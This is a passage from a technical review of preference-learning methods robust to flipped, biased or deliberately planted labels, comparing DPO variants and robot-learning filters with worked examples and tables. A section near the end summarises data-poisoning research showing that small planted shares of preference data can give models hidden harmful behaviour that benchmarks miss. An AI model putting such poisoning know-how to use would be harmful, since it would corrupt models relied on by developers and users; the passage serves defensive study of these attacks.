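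Waiting to correct labels prevents corrections based on nearly random early margins, but it also gives the model time to fit the flipped labels, after which its margins agree with them. Liang and colleagues found that under DPO the losses on clean and flipped labels became more alike from the first epoch to the second. RW-DPO's precision nevertheless rose from 17–42% after one epoch to 24–50% after two, but the two-epoch runs also used a stricter threshold for doubting a label, which would raise precision by itself.

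Limiting the total correction also helps. Liu and colleagues found that CompassDPO's results were stable for direction budgets from 5% to 40% and worse above that. They attribute the decline to the method interfering with difficult but valid pairs. ROPO keeps some weight even on labels that the model strongly contradicts. These measures limit the harm to exceptions but don't identify them.

A warm start does not help when the label errors follow a pattern that DPO itself learns. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that RW-DPO can recover the true preference direction and the clearest flips, but only in a linear model and only if the first DPO fit points the right way. The proof does not cover the settings used for the language model. The paper notes that flips tied to a feature, even if they affect a minority of pairs, can point the first fit in the wrong direction,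 and that RW-DPO then stays near that fit. In simulations with such flips, the direction error was 0.591 for DPO and 0.566 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.153 for training on the true labels.

### Errors on easy pairs

A single label contains little information about whether it is a flip. Even if the true rewards are known, and flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong with probability

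1 / (1 + e^|gap|).

That is 27% for a gap of 1 and 1.8% for a gap of 4. Finding every flip among n labels requires gaps of around log n, which is about 10 for 20,000 labels. This limit applies to every loss, so most flips on close pairs will go undetected. The extra errors from heavy-tailed noise are the ones a method has a chance of detecting.

The language-model experiments with ROPO, R3M, CompassDPO and RW-DPO all flipped labels at random. The closest thing to a test of heavy-tailed errors is a simulation of RW-DPO that flipped labels only on pairs with a true gap of at least 3.5, at overall rates of 5% and 10%. "Simple trimming" in the table drops the pairs that fit worst, much as ROPO's filter does.

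| Method | Flips found | Correct labels doubted | Share of doubted labels that were flipped | Direction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | – | 0.150 |
| R3M's ℓ1 penalty | 99% | 34.5% | 19% | 0.121 |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15.1% | 35% | 0.111 |
| Simple trimming | 94% | 0.4% | 95% | 0.095 |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% | 0.092 |
| Flip-rate likelihood | – | – | – | 0.093 |
| True labels | – | – | – | 0.078 |

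Here RW-DPO removed about 80% of the direction error caused by the flips, compared with about 2% under random flips. The two older and simpler methods did almost as well. The setting is favourable, though, because the model has the right form and close pairs have no flips.

R3M's robot experiments tested a harsher kind of error. Simulated robots learned to move from comparisons of their own behaviour, and the researchers flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest true reward gaps. On the HalfCheetah robot, with about 6% of the labels flipped, the standard method reached 94% of the performance achieved with the true reward, and R3M reached 90%. With about 25% flipped, the standard method fell to 9% and R3M to 21%. The runs varied too much to be sure that R3M did better at 25%, but both methods had clearly failed.

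Those flips always mislabeled the clearest pairs in each batch, so the errors formed a pattern that the model could learn. Heavy-tailed noise is different because it leaves most labels on easy pairs correct.

If the model can fit each kind of pair separately, discounting also doesn't undo the compression of large gaps that Cauchy noise causes. For true gaps of 1, 5 and 10, where the logistic loss gave margins of 1.0, 2.6 and 3.3, R3M with λ = 0.5 gives 1.5, 3.2 and 4.0, and ROPO with α = 14 gives 3.3, 5.2 and 6.0. All the margins are larger, but those for gaps of 5 and 10 are still far too close together. To do better, the model has to learn from other pairs that a given pair is easy, for instance because the same features decide the preference in all of them.

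## What can be guaranteed when some labels are planted?

A developer who knows an upper limit on the share of planted labels can bound the trained policy's average loss, even if an attacker chose those labels to do as much harm as possible. But collecting more data never brings the bound to zero, and the proofs rely on strong assumptions. A policy with a low average loss can also behave very badly on a few prompts. None of the experiments on the three robust versions of DPO described below included planted labels.

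### Why more data doesn't remove the error

Suppose a vast number of labels compare outputs A and B, exactly half of them favour A, and 10% of them come from an attacker. Two explanations fit equally well. Either 55.6% of honest annotators prefer A and the attacker always voted for B, or 44.4% prefer A and the attacker always voted for A. Both produce an even split, because

0.9 × 0.556 = 0.5 and 0.9 × 0.444 + 0.1 = 0.5.

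Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is 0.22 above B's in one case and 0.22 below it in the other. A developer who chooses either output loses 0.22 in reward in one of the two cases, and can't find out which case is real by collecting more labels from the same mixture.

If a share q of the labels favours A and the attacker supplied up to a share ε, the share of honest labels favouring A could be anywhere from (q − ε)/(1 − ε) to q/(1 − ε). If labels are instead flipped at random at a known rate, each recorded share corresponds to exactly one honest share. This is why rDPO's error can shrink to zero as labels accumulate, whereas R3M's bound shrinks to zero only if outliers become an ever smaller share of the data.

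### The guarantee under contamination

Mandal and colleagues consider the attacker described earlier, who can rewrite outputs as well as labels. They study general reinforcement learning, where a policy takes a series of steps and annotators compare whole sequences. They assume that the developer knows ε and that rewards are weighted sums of known features.

Their method turns the problem into offline reinforcement learning with corrupted data, which means learning from a fixed dataset with numerical rewards when some of the data is bad. Robust algorithms for that problem already existed. The full method has three steps:

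1. Fit a reward model by trimmed logistic regression. The algorithm alternates between keeping the share 1 − ε of pairs that the current model explains best and refitting the model to them. Trimming handles only bad labels, so the algorithm first filters out pairs with abnormal features.
2. Collect every reward model that explains the data nearly as well as the fitted one. The tolerance has one part that shrinks as labels accumulate and another part, proportional to ε, that doesn't.
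3. Find a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward model in this set, using a robust offline algorithm.

Optimising for the least favourable reward is called pessimistic training. How much value the policy can still lose depends on coverage, which is how well the recorded outputs represent what a good policy would do. Uniform coverage means that the paired outputs differ along every feature, so the labels contain information about every weight. The developer can then skip the last two steps and optimise the fitted reward directly. A weaker condition, a low relative condition number, requires variation only along the features that matter for the target policy. An alternative condition, a bounded generalised coverage ratio, uses the target policy's average features.

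| Coverage assumption | How the loss grows | Size at ε = 1%, without constants | Cut in ε that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | roughly ε | 0.01 | 2-fold |
| Generalised coverage ratio | √ε | 0.10 | 4-fold |
| Relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 16-fold |

The table omits constants that grow with the number of features and steps, so it compares rates, not actual losses. The full bounds also contain a term that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pairs. Mandal and colleagues assume the dataset is large enough for the contamination term to dominate.

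The slow ε^(1/4) rate comes partly from the algorithm. The existing robust method returns a policy and its estimated value, but pessimistic training also requires an estimate of how that value changes with the reward. The developer has to get this by rerunning the method with many slightly different rewards, which magnifies errors. The number of runs grows like 1/ε³, which is a million at ε = 1% before other factors. For the generalised coverage ratio, Mandal and colleagues designed a robust algorithm that directly returns how the value changes with the reward. Its number of runs grows only like 1/ε.

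An attacker can also cause an error as large as the square root of the planted fraction by concentrating the planted labels on one kind of answer. Suppose 1% of the labels are planted, and all of them promote a kind of answer that the original policy produces 1% of the time. If training raises that rate to 10%, the reward is wrong for 10% of the trained policy's outputs, which is the square root of 1%. A policy that stays close to outputs that the data covers well is less exposed.

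Mandal and colleagues tested the approach only in a preliminary simulation with a large grid world. They left its effect on language models to future work.

### Guarantees that cover DPO

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) analyses DPO and two-stage training together. The paper assumes an attacker who reads the data and then sets the labels of a limited share of pairs, but can't change the outputs. If rewards are linear in known features, or the policy is log-linear, both methods amount to estimating the weights of a logistic regression. In the simplest two-stage version, the policy's loss is at most twice the error in those weights.

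Zhou and colleagues describe Mandal's earlier bounds as either suboptimal or reliant on proofs with gaps. They also say that rDPO's proof supports a rate of only 1/n^(1/4) for the trained policy, where n is the number of labels, which is slower than the rate the rDPO paper claims. They prove a rate of 1/√n for the same random flips.

*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), by most of the same group, drops the linear assumption. It replaces the logistic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. This loss can't exceed 1, whereas the logistic loss has no upper limit. A label also gets less weight when the model's prediction strongly contradicts it. At a margin of −4, the weight is about 14% of what it is at a margin of zero. The method also adds a stricter penalty for making outputs much more likely than they are under the reference policy.

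The resulting bound on the loss in value is proportional to

e^(2R) · ( √(log(number of candidate policies) / n) + √ε ),

where R is the largest possible reward. The √ε term remains however large n becomes. The exponential factor makes the bound very loose. If rewards run from 0 to 3, it is about 400, so with 1% of labels planted the formula gives about 40, although no policy can lose more than 3. Ignoring the remaining constants, the bound becomes informative only when fewer than about 0.006% of labels are bad.

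The attacker here is also weaker than Mandal's. The paper uses Huber's own version of contamination, in which bad labels occur at random, so no pair's preference probability can move by more than ε. Zhou and colleagues think this property could improve the √ε term to ε. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which extends the problem to several interacting agents, likewise describes linear growth in ε as the best possible guarantee for related linear problems.

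Correcting for random flips can make planted labels more harmful. Some systems deliberately flip labels to protect annotators' privacy. The learner then divides by 1 − 2f, where f is the flip rate, to restore the original preference on average. If an attacker plants labels after the privacy flips, this correction enlarges their effect too. In the SquareχPO bound, a flip rate of 40% multiplies the contamination term by 2.2. rDPO uses the same factor to undo random flips, so it should also give planted labels more influence than DPO does.

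### Dr. DPO and the direction of the worst case

Distributionally robust training minimises the average loss under the worst data distribution among those close to the recorded dataset. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it to prepare a model for users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that in this kind of robust DPO, the worst distribution concentrates on pairs with high loss.

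Worst-case training gives more weight to examples with high loss, which makes sense if those examples come from an under-represented group. But a planted label also has high loss once the model has learned to contradict it, so worst-case training increases its weight too.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced Dr. DPO, which reweights pairs in the other direction. Its uncertainty set contains reweighted versions of the dataset within a fixed KL divergence of the original. The loss is

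−β′ · log( average of σ(m)^(1/β′) ),

where m is the usual DPO margin and β′ controls how strongly the method discounts poorly fitting pairs. In the gradient, each pair's ordinary weight σ(−m) gains a factor proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′). At the default β′ = 1, this has the same shape as Hölder-DPO with γ = 1, so Dr. DPO was already redescending.

Dr. DPO's formula selects the distribution with the highest likelihood, which is the most favourable one, although Wu and colleagues describe the method as optimising against the worst case. In their example, two pairs have losses of 0.1 and 1.0. With β′ = 0.1, Dr. DPO gives them weights of about 2 and 0, while a worst-case method would give more weight to the pair with the higher loss.

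The difference undermines the stated guarantee. Wu and colleagues present the Dr. DPO loss as an upper bound on the loss under distributions in the set, up to an error that disappears with more data. If "the loss" here means the ordinary DPO loss, the bound can't hold for every distribution in the set, because the set includes the original dataset, whose average loss in the example is 0.55, above the Dr. DPO loss of 0.17.

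The experiments are more encouraging, though they used only randomly flipped labels. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred replies.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
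| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO did best throughout. Its policies moved no further from the reference policy than DPO's, so a larger departure from the reference doesn't explain the gain. But flipping 40% of the labels raised its win rate by five points while lowering its accuracy by seven. Better handling of flips can't by itself explain the rise in win rate, which may reflect variation between runs or the judge's preferences.

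### DPO-PRO

DPO-PRO keeps the prompts and outputs fixed and allows only the preference probabilities to vary. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) argues that other robust versions of DPO are too conservative because they also account for very unlikely prompts and outputs. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) gave the same formula a month earlier.

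Each pair needs a soft label q, for instance from several votes. The uncertainty set contains every probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q),

where ρ sets its size. DPO-PRO trains on the p in this range that conflicts most with the model's current preference. Unless p reaches 0 or 1, this equals the DPO loss on q plus a penalty:

√(ρ · q(1 − q)) · |m|.

The penalty discourages large margins, especially when annotators are divided. If 74% of labels favour A and ρ = 0.1, the set runs from 60% to 88%, and training settles at 60%, which reduces the margin from 1.05 to 0.41. If random flips had already reduced a true preference of 90% to 74%, DPO-PRO would shrink it further. At the same ρ, the model learns no preference from a pair on which 65% of annotators agree.

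With a single hard label, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty vanishes and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers who want the penalty's protection smooth hard labels first.

They trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, using a reward model's preferences as the truth. They added noise by mixing each soft label with its reverse, which made the labels less certain without randomly flipping any. The table gives the share of prompts on which the reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen one.

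| Noise level | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.8% | 29.4% | 32.6% | 27.2% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 24.1% |

At 30% noise, both DPO and Dr. DPO did better than DPO-PRO on this measure, although Kim and colleagues say that DPO-PRO beat the other methods at every noise level. The large set helped only at 60%, where the soft labels favour the worse output. Any method that learns less from such labels does less harm, so the improvement at 60% is weak evidence that DPO-PRO finds the right answer.

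In another test, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) wrote reward functions for allocating phone calls in a maternal health programme. Without added noise, the win rate was 55.0% for DPO and 35.3% for DPO-PRO. With 30% noise, it was 45.0% for DPO and 63.9% for DPO-PRO. Noise shouldn't raise DPO-PRO's win rate by almost 29 points, so neither gap between the methods is a reliable estimate of how much DPO-PRO hurts without added noise or helps with it.

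### Pessimism and its price

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, put the uncertainty on the rewards. Each output's true reward may lie anywhere within κ of its estimate, and κ is larger for outputs with few comparisons. The least favourable reward is always the estimate minus κ, so the best pessimistic policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_DPO(y|x) · e^(−κ/β).

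This requires no new training loss. A developer can train with DPO and then reduce the probability of the uncertain outputs.

To see the downside in a small example, suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, β is 1, and their estimated rewards are 2 and 1. B has so many comparisons that its κ is practically zero, while A has few. The second-to-last column gives the policy's average reward if the estimate for A is correct, and the last column gives it if planted labels have inflated that estimate from a true value of 0.

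| κ for A | Probability of A | Average reward, estimate correct | Average reward, A's true reward is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 1.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 27% | 1.27 | 0.73 |

The widest interval lowers the reward by 0.46 if the data are clean and raises it by 0.46 if the labels are planted. If these are the only two possibilities, it raises the expected reward only when planting is more likely than not. A developer might still choose it to avoid the worst outcome.

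When Ahmed and colleagues doubled the randomness of their grid world, the pessimistic policy earned 0.609 on average, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and broke the safety constraints 73% less often. Their language-model test provides little support for pessimism. Reweighting a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model left its accuracy on HH-RLHF at 58%, with a confidence interval that included 50%. The average gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected replies rose slightly, although pessimism should make a model more cautious.

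### Does the uncertainty set contain the honest data?

A worst-case guarantee is useful only if the set of preference probabilities it covers contains the true one. For DPO-PRO, this depends on how the attacker spreads planted votes across pairs. Suppose ten people label each pair and 60% of honest annotators prefer A. If one of the ten votes is planted for B, 54% of the votes favour A on average. With ρ = 0.03, the set then runs from 45% to 63%, which includes the honest 60%. If the attacker supplies all ten votes, the share of votes for A, q, is 0 and the set contains only 0. DPO-PRO therefore applies no penalty when the planted votes are unanimous.

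Ahmed's intervals have a similar weakness. They contain the true rewards with high probability if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and they narrow as comparisons accumulate. An attacker who adds many labels favouring A raises A's estimated reward and reduces its κ. Mandal's set, by contrast, keeps a minimum width because its tolerance includes a term proportional to ε.

The set of distributions that Dr. DPO considers can include the honest data. If 10% of labels are planted, removing them gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the recorded one is log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. But Dr. DPO trains on the most favourable distribution in the set, which may not be the honest one. Suppose a rare topic has 100 labels and 80 of them are planted in favour of the same kind of answer. If the model can fit the topic separately, it minimises the loss with β′ = 1 by giving the planted answer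 a 100% chance of being better. Ordinary DPO would settle at 80%. Trimming the pairs that fit worst would also tend to remove the 20 honest labels.

Mandal's guarantee allows for such concentration, but it bounds only the policy's average value. If the topic accounts for 0.1% of prompts and the policy gives the worst possible answer to all of them, its average value falls by at most 0.1% of the reward range. This could still be a serious failure for the people who ask about the topic.

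### How small a planted share can change a model?

Studies of deliberate contamination suggest that this gap between average value and rare behaviour matters in practice. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which planting 0.5% of the preference data was enough to give DPO models harmful hidden behaviour, and another study in which changing 0.3% of labels was enough to manipulate a model despite conventional defences.

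Planting a larger share of the labels changes a model's behaviour more, though probably with diminishing returns. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the PoisonBench study found a log-linear relation between the planted share and the change in behaviour. If the change grows with the logarithm of the share, raising the share from 0.5% to 1% changes behaviour as much as raising it from 5% to 10%.

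A model can learn a planted preference without fully acting on it. With 10% planted pairs, the DPO models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) learned to rank the planted answers first almost every time, but what they wrote only partly reflected this preference, possibly because DPO rewards only relative changes in probability. The models also continued to improve on the ordinary benchmark, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem.

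Guarantees based on the share of planted labels may also be poorly suited to attacks that need only a fixed number of examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number needed stayed nearly constant as training datasets grew. Those experiments didn't use preference labels, but if the same holds for preference training, a larger dataset would reduce ε and tighten the bound on average value without making the attack harder. The paper suggests that further training on clean data may eventually remove the planted behaviour in some settings, but it didn't test whether the behaviour would survive realistic safety training.

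## What if the errors are not random?

Instance-dependent noise does the most harm when the errors consistently favour one feature, such as length or a confident tone. Because these errors are consistent, a model learns them as easily as a real preference, and more labels only reinforce them. Some methods try to model such errors or leave them out of training, but each depends on an assumption that can't be confirmed from the labels alone.

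### How a minority of errors reverses the order

Suppose answers can be correct or wrong and long or short, and only correctness matters. In 80% of pairs, the answers are equally long, and annotators pick the correct one 95% of the time. In the other 20%, the correct answer is short and the wrong one is long, and annotators pick the long one 75% of the time. The overall flip rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 75% = 19%.

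A reward model with one weight for correctness and one for length can fit both kinds of pair exactly. The table compares its margins with those from random flips at the same overall rate.

| Pair | Wrong labels | Margin for the correct answer | Margin with 19% random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 5% | 2.94 | 1.45 |
| Short and correct against long and wrong | 75% | −1.10 | 1.45 |

The random flips only shrink the margins, but the length-related errors reverse the order on the second kind of pair. The model learns a weight of 2.94 for correctness and 4.04 for length, so making a wrong answer longer raises its score more than correcting it. A larger dataset would give more precise estimates of the same weights.

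Ordinary validation would favour the biased model. It matches 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91% of new labels from the same annotators, while a model that always ranks the correct answer first matches only 81%.

Remedies for random flips can make a model less accurate when the errors are not random. If a developer gives rDPO the true average flip rate of 19%, the predicted chance that the short correct answer is better falls from 25% to about 10%. Losses that discount suspect labels also favor the wrong answer here, because the labels that contradict the trained model on these pairs are the correct ones. This fits the result in *Learning Where It Matters* that length-dependent flips at a rate of 10% hurt DPO's accuracy far more than random flips at 40%.

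### How RIME filters labels

Researchers have studied such filters in detail in simulated robots trained from preferences, where each label indicates which of two short clips of a robot's behaviour is better. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a filter on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors, so a label with a high loss early in training is probably wrong.

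RIME measures the KL divergence between each label and the reward model's prediction. For a hard label, this is simply the ordinary loss, −log of the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. The filter then works as follows:

1. It keeps labels whose loss is below a moving threshold.
2. It reverses labels whose loss is above 3 · log 10, or about 6.9, which means that the model gives the labelled winner a chance of less than 0.1%.
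3. It ignores the labels in between.

The threshold comes from a simple bound. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives the true winner a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so every wrong label has a loss of at least

−log(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2.

For ρ = 0.1 this is 2.35, far above the loss of any correct label. RIME estimates ρ from the labels it accepted as correct in the previous update. It also adds a tolerance, because a robot's behaviour keeps changing and unfamiliar clips can have high losses even when their labels are correct. The tolerance depends on how much the losses vary, and it shrinks during training. To make the first selections less arbitrary, Cheng and colleagues pre-train the reward model on a bonus for exploring new states.

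With 30% of the labels flipped at random, RIME succeeded at pressing a button in 80% of trials. PEBBLE, the method it builds on, succeeded in 22%, and PEBBLE with label smoothing in 28%. But RIME did not help on the running robot HalfCheetah, where its return (total reward collected) averaged 602 over five error rates, against 605 for PEBBLE.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no robotics background to label clips of a hopping robot learning to backflip. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with an expert-designed reward, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. So the filter can still work when real errors are common, though this was a single task.

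The bound assumes that the model already fits every correct label well, which isn't true in the length example. Once the model has learned the bias, correct labels on the second kind of pair have a loss of 1.39 and wrong ones a loss of 0.29. Any threshold between these two values would remove the correct labels and keep the wrong ones.

### Which structured errors do harm?

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on errors that depend on the clips. They used three walking and running robots and three robot-arm tasks. A script labelled each pair by its true return, and the researchers then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels according to one of several rules:

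- Similarity noise flips pairs of clips that are alike, measured either on the raw data or on a compressed representation learned by a neural network.
- Magnitude noise flips pairs that differ in a physical feature, such as the torque at the joints.
- Margin noise flips the pairs that the current reward model scores most nearly equal.
- Hybrid noise combines margin noise with one of the other rules.

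They also tried an adversarial rule that flips the labels RIME is least likely to catch, and they used vision-language models as annotators.

The table gives average returns on HalfCheetah with 40% of labels flipped. PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF have no mechanism for handling noise.

| Flipping rule | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Similarity (raw data) | 270 | 231 | 206 | 93 |
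| Magnitude | 114 | 135 | 123 | 136 |
| Margin | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Magnitude and margin | 79 | 56 | 119 | 96 |
| Similarity and margin | 0.04 | 280 | 240 | 73 |

RIME did best under random flips and similarity noise but learned almost nothing under margin noise, alone or combined with similarity noise. On a pair with nearly equal scores, a label and its reverse both have a loss of about 0.69, so the filter can't use the loss to separate correct labels from flipped ones. The flips also change with the model, so each accepted error can affect which labels are flipped next.

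Structured noise wasn't always harder than random noise. On the three walking and running robots, RIME's average return was lower under structured noise than under random noise in 20 of 24 comparisons at a 10% flip rate, but in only 11 of 24 at 20%. On the button task with 40% of labels flipped, its return was 2,907 when the flips depended on how far the arm moved and 1,238 when they were random. Li and colleagues suggest that flips concentrated on one visible feature are easier to detect.

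According to the abstract, methods without noise handling can outperform the noise-robust method "in the majority of settings". That majority includes every setting in which any of three rivals beat RIME, which happened in 94% of settings on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, at least one rival would beat RIME 75% of the time, so the Walker and Quadruped figures favour RIME. Compared with PEBBLE alone, RIME had the higher average return in 54 of the 84 settings with structured noise on these robots, excluding the adversarial rule. RIME lacked an advantage mainly on HalfCheetah, where it had none over PEBBLE in the 2024 experiments either. Each average comes from only five runs, and the runs varied widely.

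Errors between similar outputs can be almost harmless. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model mislabelled 45.8% of pairs on a pole-balancing task, but the agent trained on its labels scored −201, where zero is best. An agent trained on labels randomly flipped at the same rate scored −2,237. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of images with nearly the same pole angle, so the agent learned little that was wrong from the reversed labels. On a harder football task, no agent succeeded with either kind of error, even when a 72-billion-parameter model provided the labels.

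These simulations don't directly test a bias towards longer answers. They use rules to select which pairs to flip, and each flip reverses the true order, whatever it was. An annotator who always favours the longer answer makes mistakes only when the shorter one is better.

### Learning a flip probability for each pair

Instead of filtering labels by their loss, a developer can try to learn where flips happen. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, a paper accepted for the AAAI 2026 conference, propose FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO). It treats each label as the result of a Bradley-Terry choice followed by a possible flip, whose probability ε depends on the pair. Its loss is the flip-rate likelihood from earlier sections, with a separate ε for each pair. A small logistic regression predicts ε from six features of the pair, namely the average and the absolute difference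 of the two answers' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the policy, and of their DPO rewards. With p = σ(m) as the policy's probability that the labelled winner is better, the weight of a label in the gradient is

(1 − p) · (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε].

When the policy is undecided about a pair, this equals ½ − ε. A label with ε = 0 has the ordinary DPO weight of 0.5, one with ε = 0.2 has a weight of 0.3, and one with ε = 0.5 has no effect. At ε = 0.75 the weight is −0.25, so training raises the probability of the labelled loser instead.

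In the length example, correcting for flip probabilities of 5% and 75% would restore the right order. Only 25% of labels favour the short correct answer, but with the 75% flip probability, solving 0.25 = 0.75 + (1 − 2 × 0.75) · p gives p = 1.

FA-DPO has to learn the flip model and the policy together. It starts with a warm-up that uses the partly trained policy to fit the flip model, then alternates between updating the two. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it. Training takes about as much compute in total as DPO.

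To test the method, Xu and colleagues flipped labels in UltraFeedback and in Anthropic's HH_Golden, where the preferred and rejected replies differ widely in quality. They used a randomly initialised logistic model of each pair's features to choose which labels to flip. The table shows the results on clean test pairs with 40% of labels flipped. Win rates are against the model before preference training, as judged by DeepSeek-V3 for Pythia and GPT-4o for the larger models. "Best other" is the best of cDPO, rDPO, ROPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference policy).

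| Model and dataset | Accuracy: DPO | Best other | FA-DPO | Win rate: DPO | Best other | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 67.3% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% | 26.9% | 54.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% | 35.4% | 45.0% | 59.0% |

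FA-DPO's accuracy hardly depended on the flip rate. With Pythia on UltraFeedback, it was 67.2% at a flip rate of 10% and 70.8% at 40%. This is possible because the simulation flipped every label whose computed flip probability exceeded 0.8. A model that learns this fixed rule can undo the flips, which would be impossible if they were random.

The simulation therefore suits the method well. The flips came from the same type of model that FA-DPO fits, although Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features. Results without added flips are better evidence about natural errors. In those results, FA-DPO raised Pythia's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was 66.9%, practically the same as DPO's 67.0%.

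The flip model also can't represent a simple preference for long answers. All six features stay the same when the two answers swap places, so they don't indicate which one is longer. If the dataset contained long correct answers paired with short wrong ones, annotators would label those pairs almost perfectly. But their length features would match those of the mislabelled pairs, so a flip model that relied on length would give both the same flip probability. Adding the signed length difference would remove this limitation, but the model would then need another way to tell bias from preference.

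### Leaving out labels that don't fit their neighbours

Pan and colleagues, whose noise estimates for public datasets appeared earlier, leave suspect labels out of training. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. It works on replies individually labelled good or bad, not on pairs of replies.

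One collection contains the replies with their recorded labels, and the other contains the same replies with the reward model's predictions. Matching the label of reply i with the prediction for reply j costs

(distance between the two texts)² + loss(label of i, prediction for j).

The distance comes from a fixed language-model embedding, which represents each text as a list of numbers. A match is good only if the texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. Ordinary optimal transport must match every label, including the wrong ones, whereas SelectiveRM must match only a share κ of them, so the solver leaves out the labels that fit worst. The reward model then takes a training step on the matched labels, and the process repeats.

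For example, suppose five replies are nearly identical, the model gives each a 90% chance of being good, and annotators labelled four good and one bad. The loss is about 0.1 for each good label and 2.3 for the bad one. Setting κ = 0.8 removes the bad label. Pan and colleagues found that the best κ was roughly one minus the noise rate, so a developer still needs an estimate of that rate.

SelectiveRM was compared with 15 other methods for noisy labels on three datasets, with training labels flipped and test sets left unchanged. The table gives R², the share of the variation in test labels that the predictions explain. ILDE, which estimates a soft label for each example, was the strongest of the other 15 methods.

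| Dataset | Ordinary training | ILDE | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.087 | 0.275 | 0.308 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.395 | 0.456 | 0.461 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.752 | 0.772 |

Most of the gain came from leaving labels out. On HelpSteer, a version without text similarity that dropped hard-to-match labels reached 0.279, while a version that used text similarity and matched every label reached 0.259.

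Pan and colleagues also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 then scored its safety on three tests of resistance to harmful requests. Compared with ordinary reward training, the score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on the first test, from 0.217 to 0.268 on the second, and from 0.658 to 0.684 on the third.

In the main comparison, SelectiveRM trained only a small network on top of embeddings from an existing reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. The existing model had already been trained on other preference data, which may have made the errors easier to spot. The theory bounds the error only on the labels that SelectiveRM keeps, and it assumes that the loss obeys the triangle inequality, which squared error and cross-entropy do not.

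SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels agree with the labels of similar texts more than wrong labels do. A bias shared by annotators violates this assumption. If annotators mislabeled four of the five similar replies because of their length, SelectiveRM would discard the fifth label, which is correct. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work poorly when errors follow patterns as regular as those in clean data.

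### Bias or preference?

No method can solve this problem from the labels alone. For the short correct answer in the length example, the data provide one number, the 25% of labels in its favour. The model needs two, the true preference p and the flip probability ε, and many combinations fit equally well:

| True preference for the short correct answer | Flip probability |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0% |
| 10% | 19% |
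| 90% | 81% |
| 100% | 75% |

In the first row, people prefer the long answer three times out of four. In the last row, they never prefer it, and most of the labels are mistakes. The two rows call for opposite policies, but any given dataset of these labels is equally likely under both.

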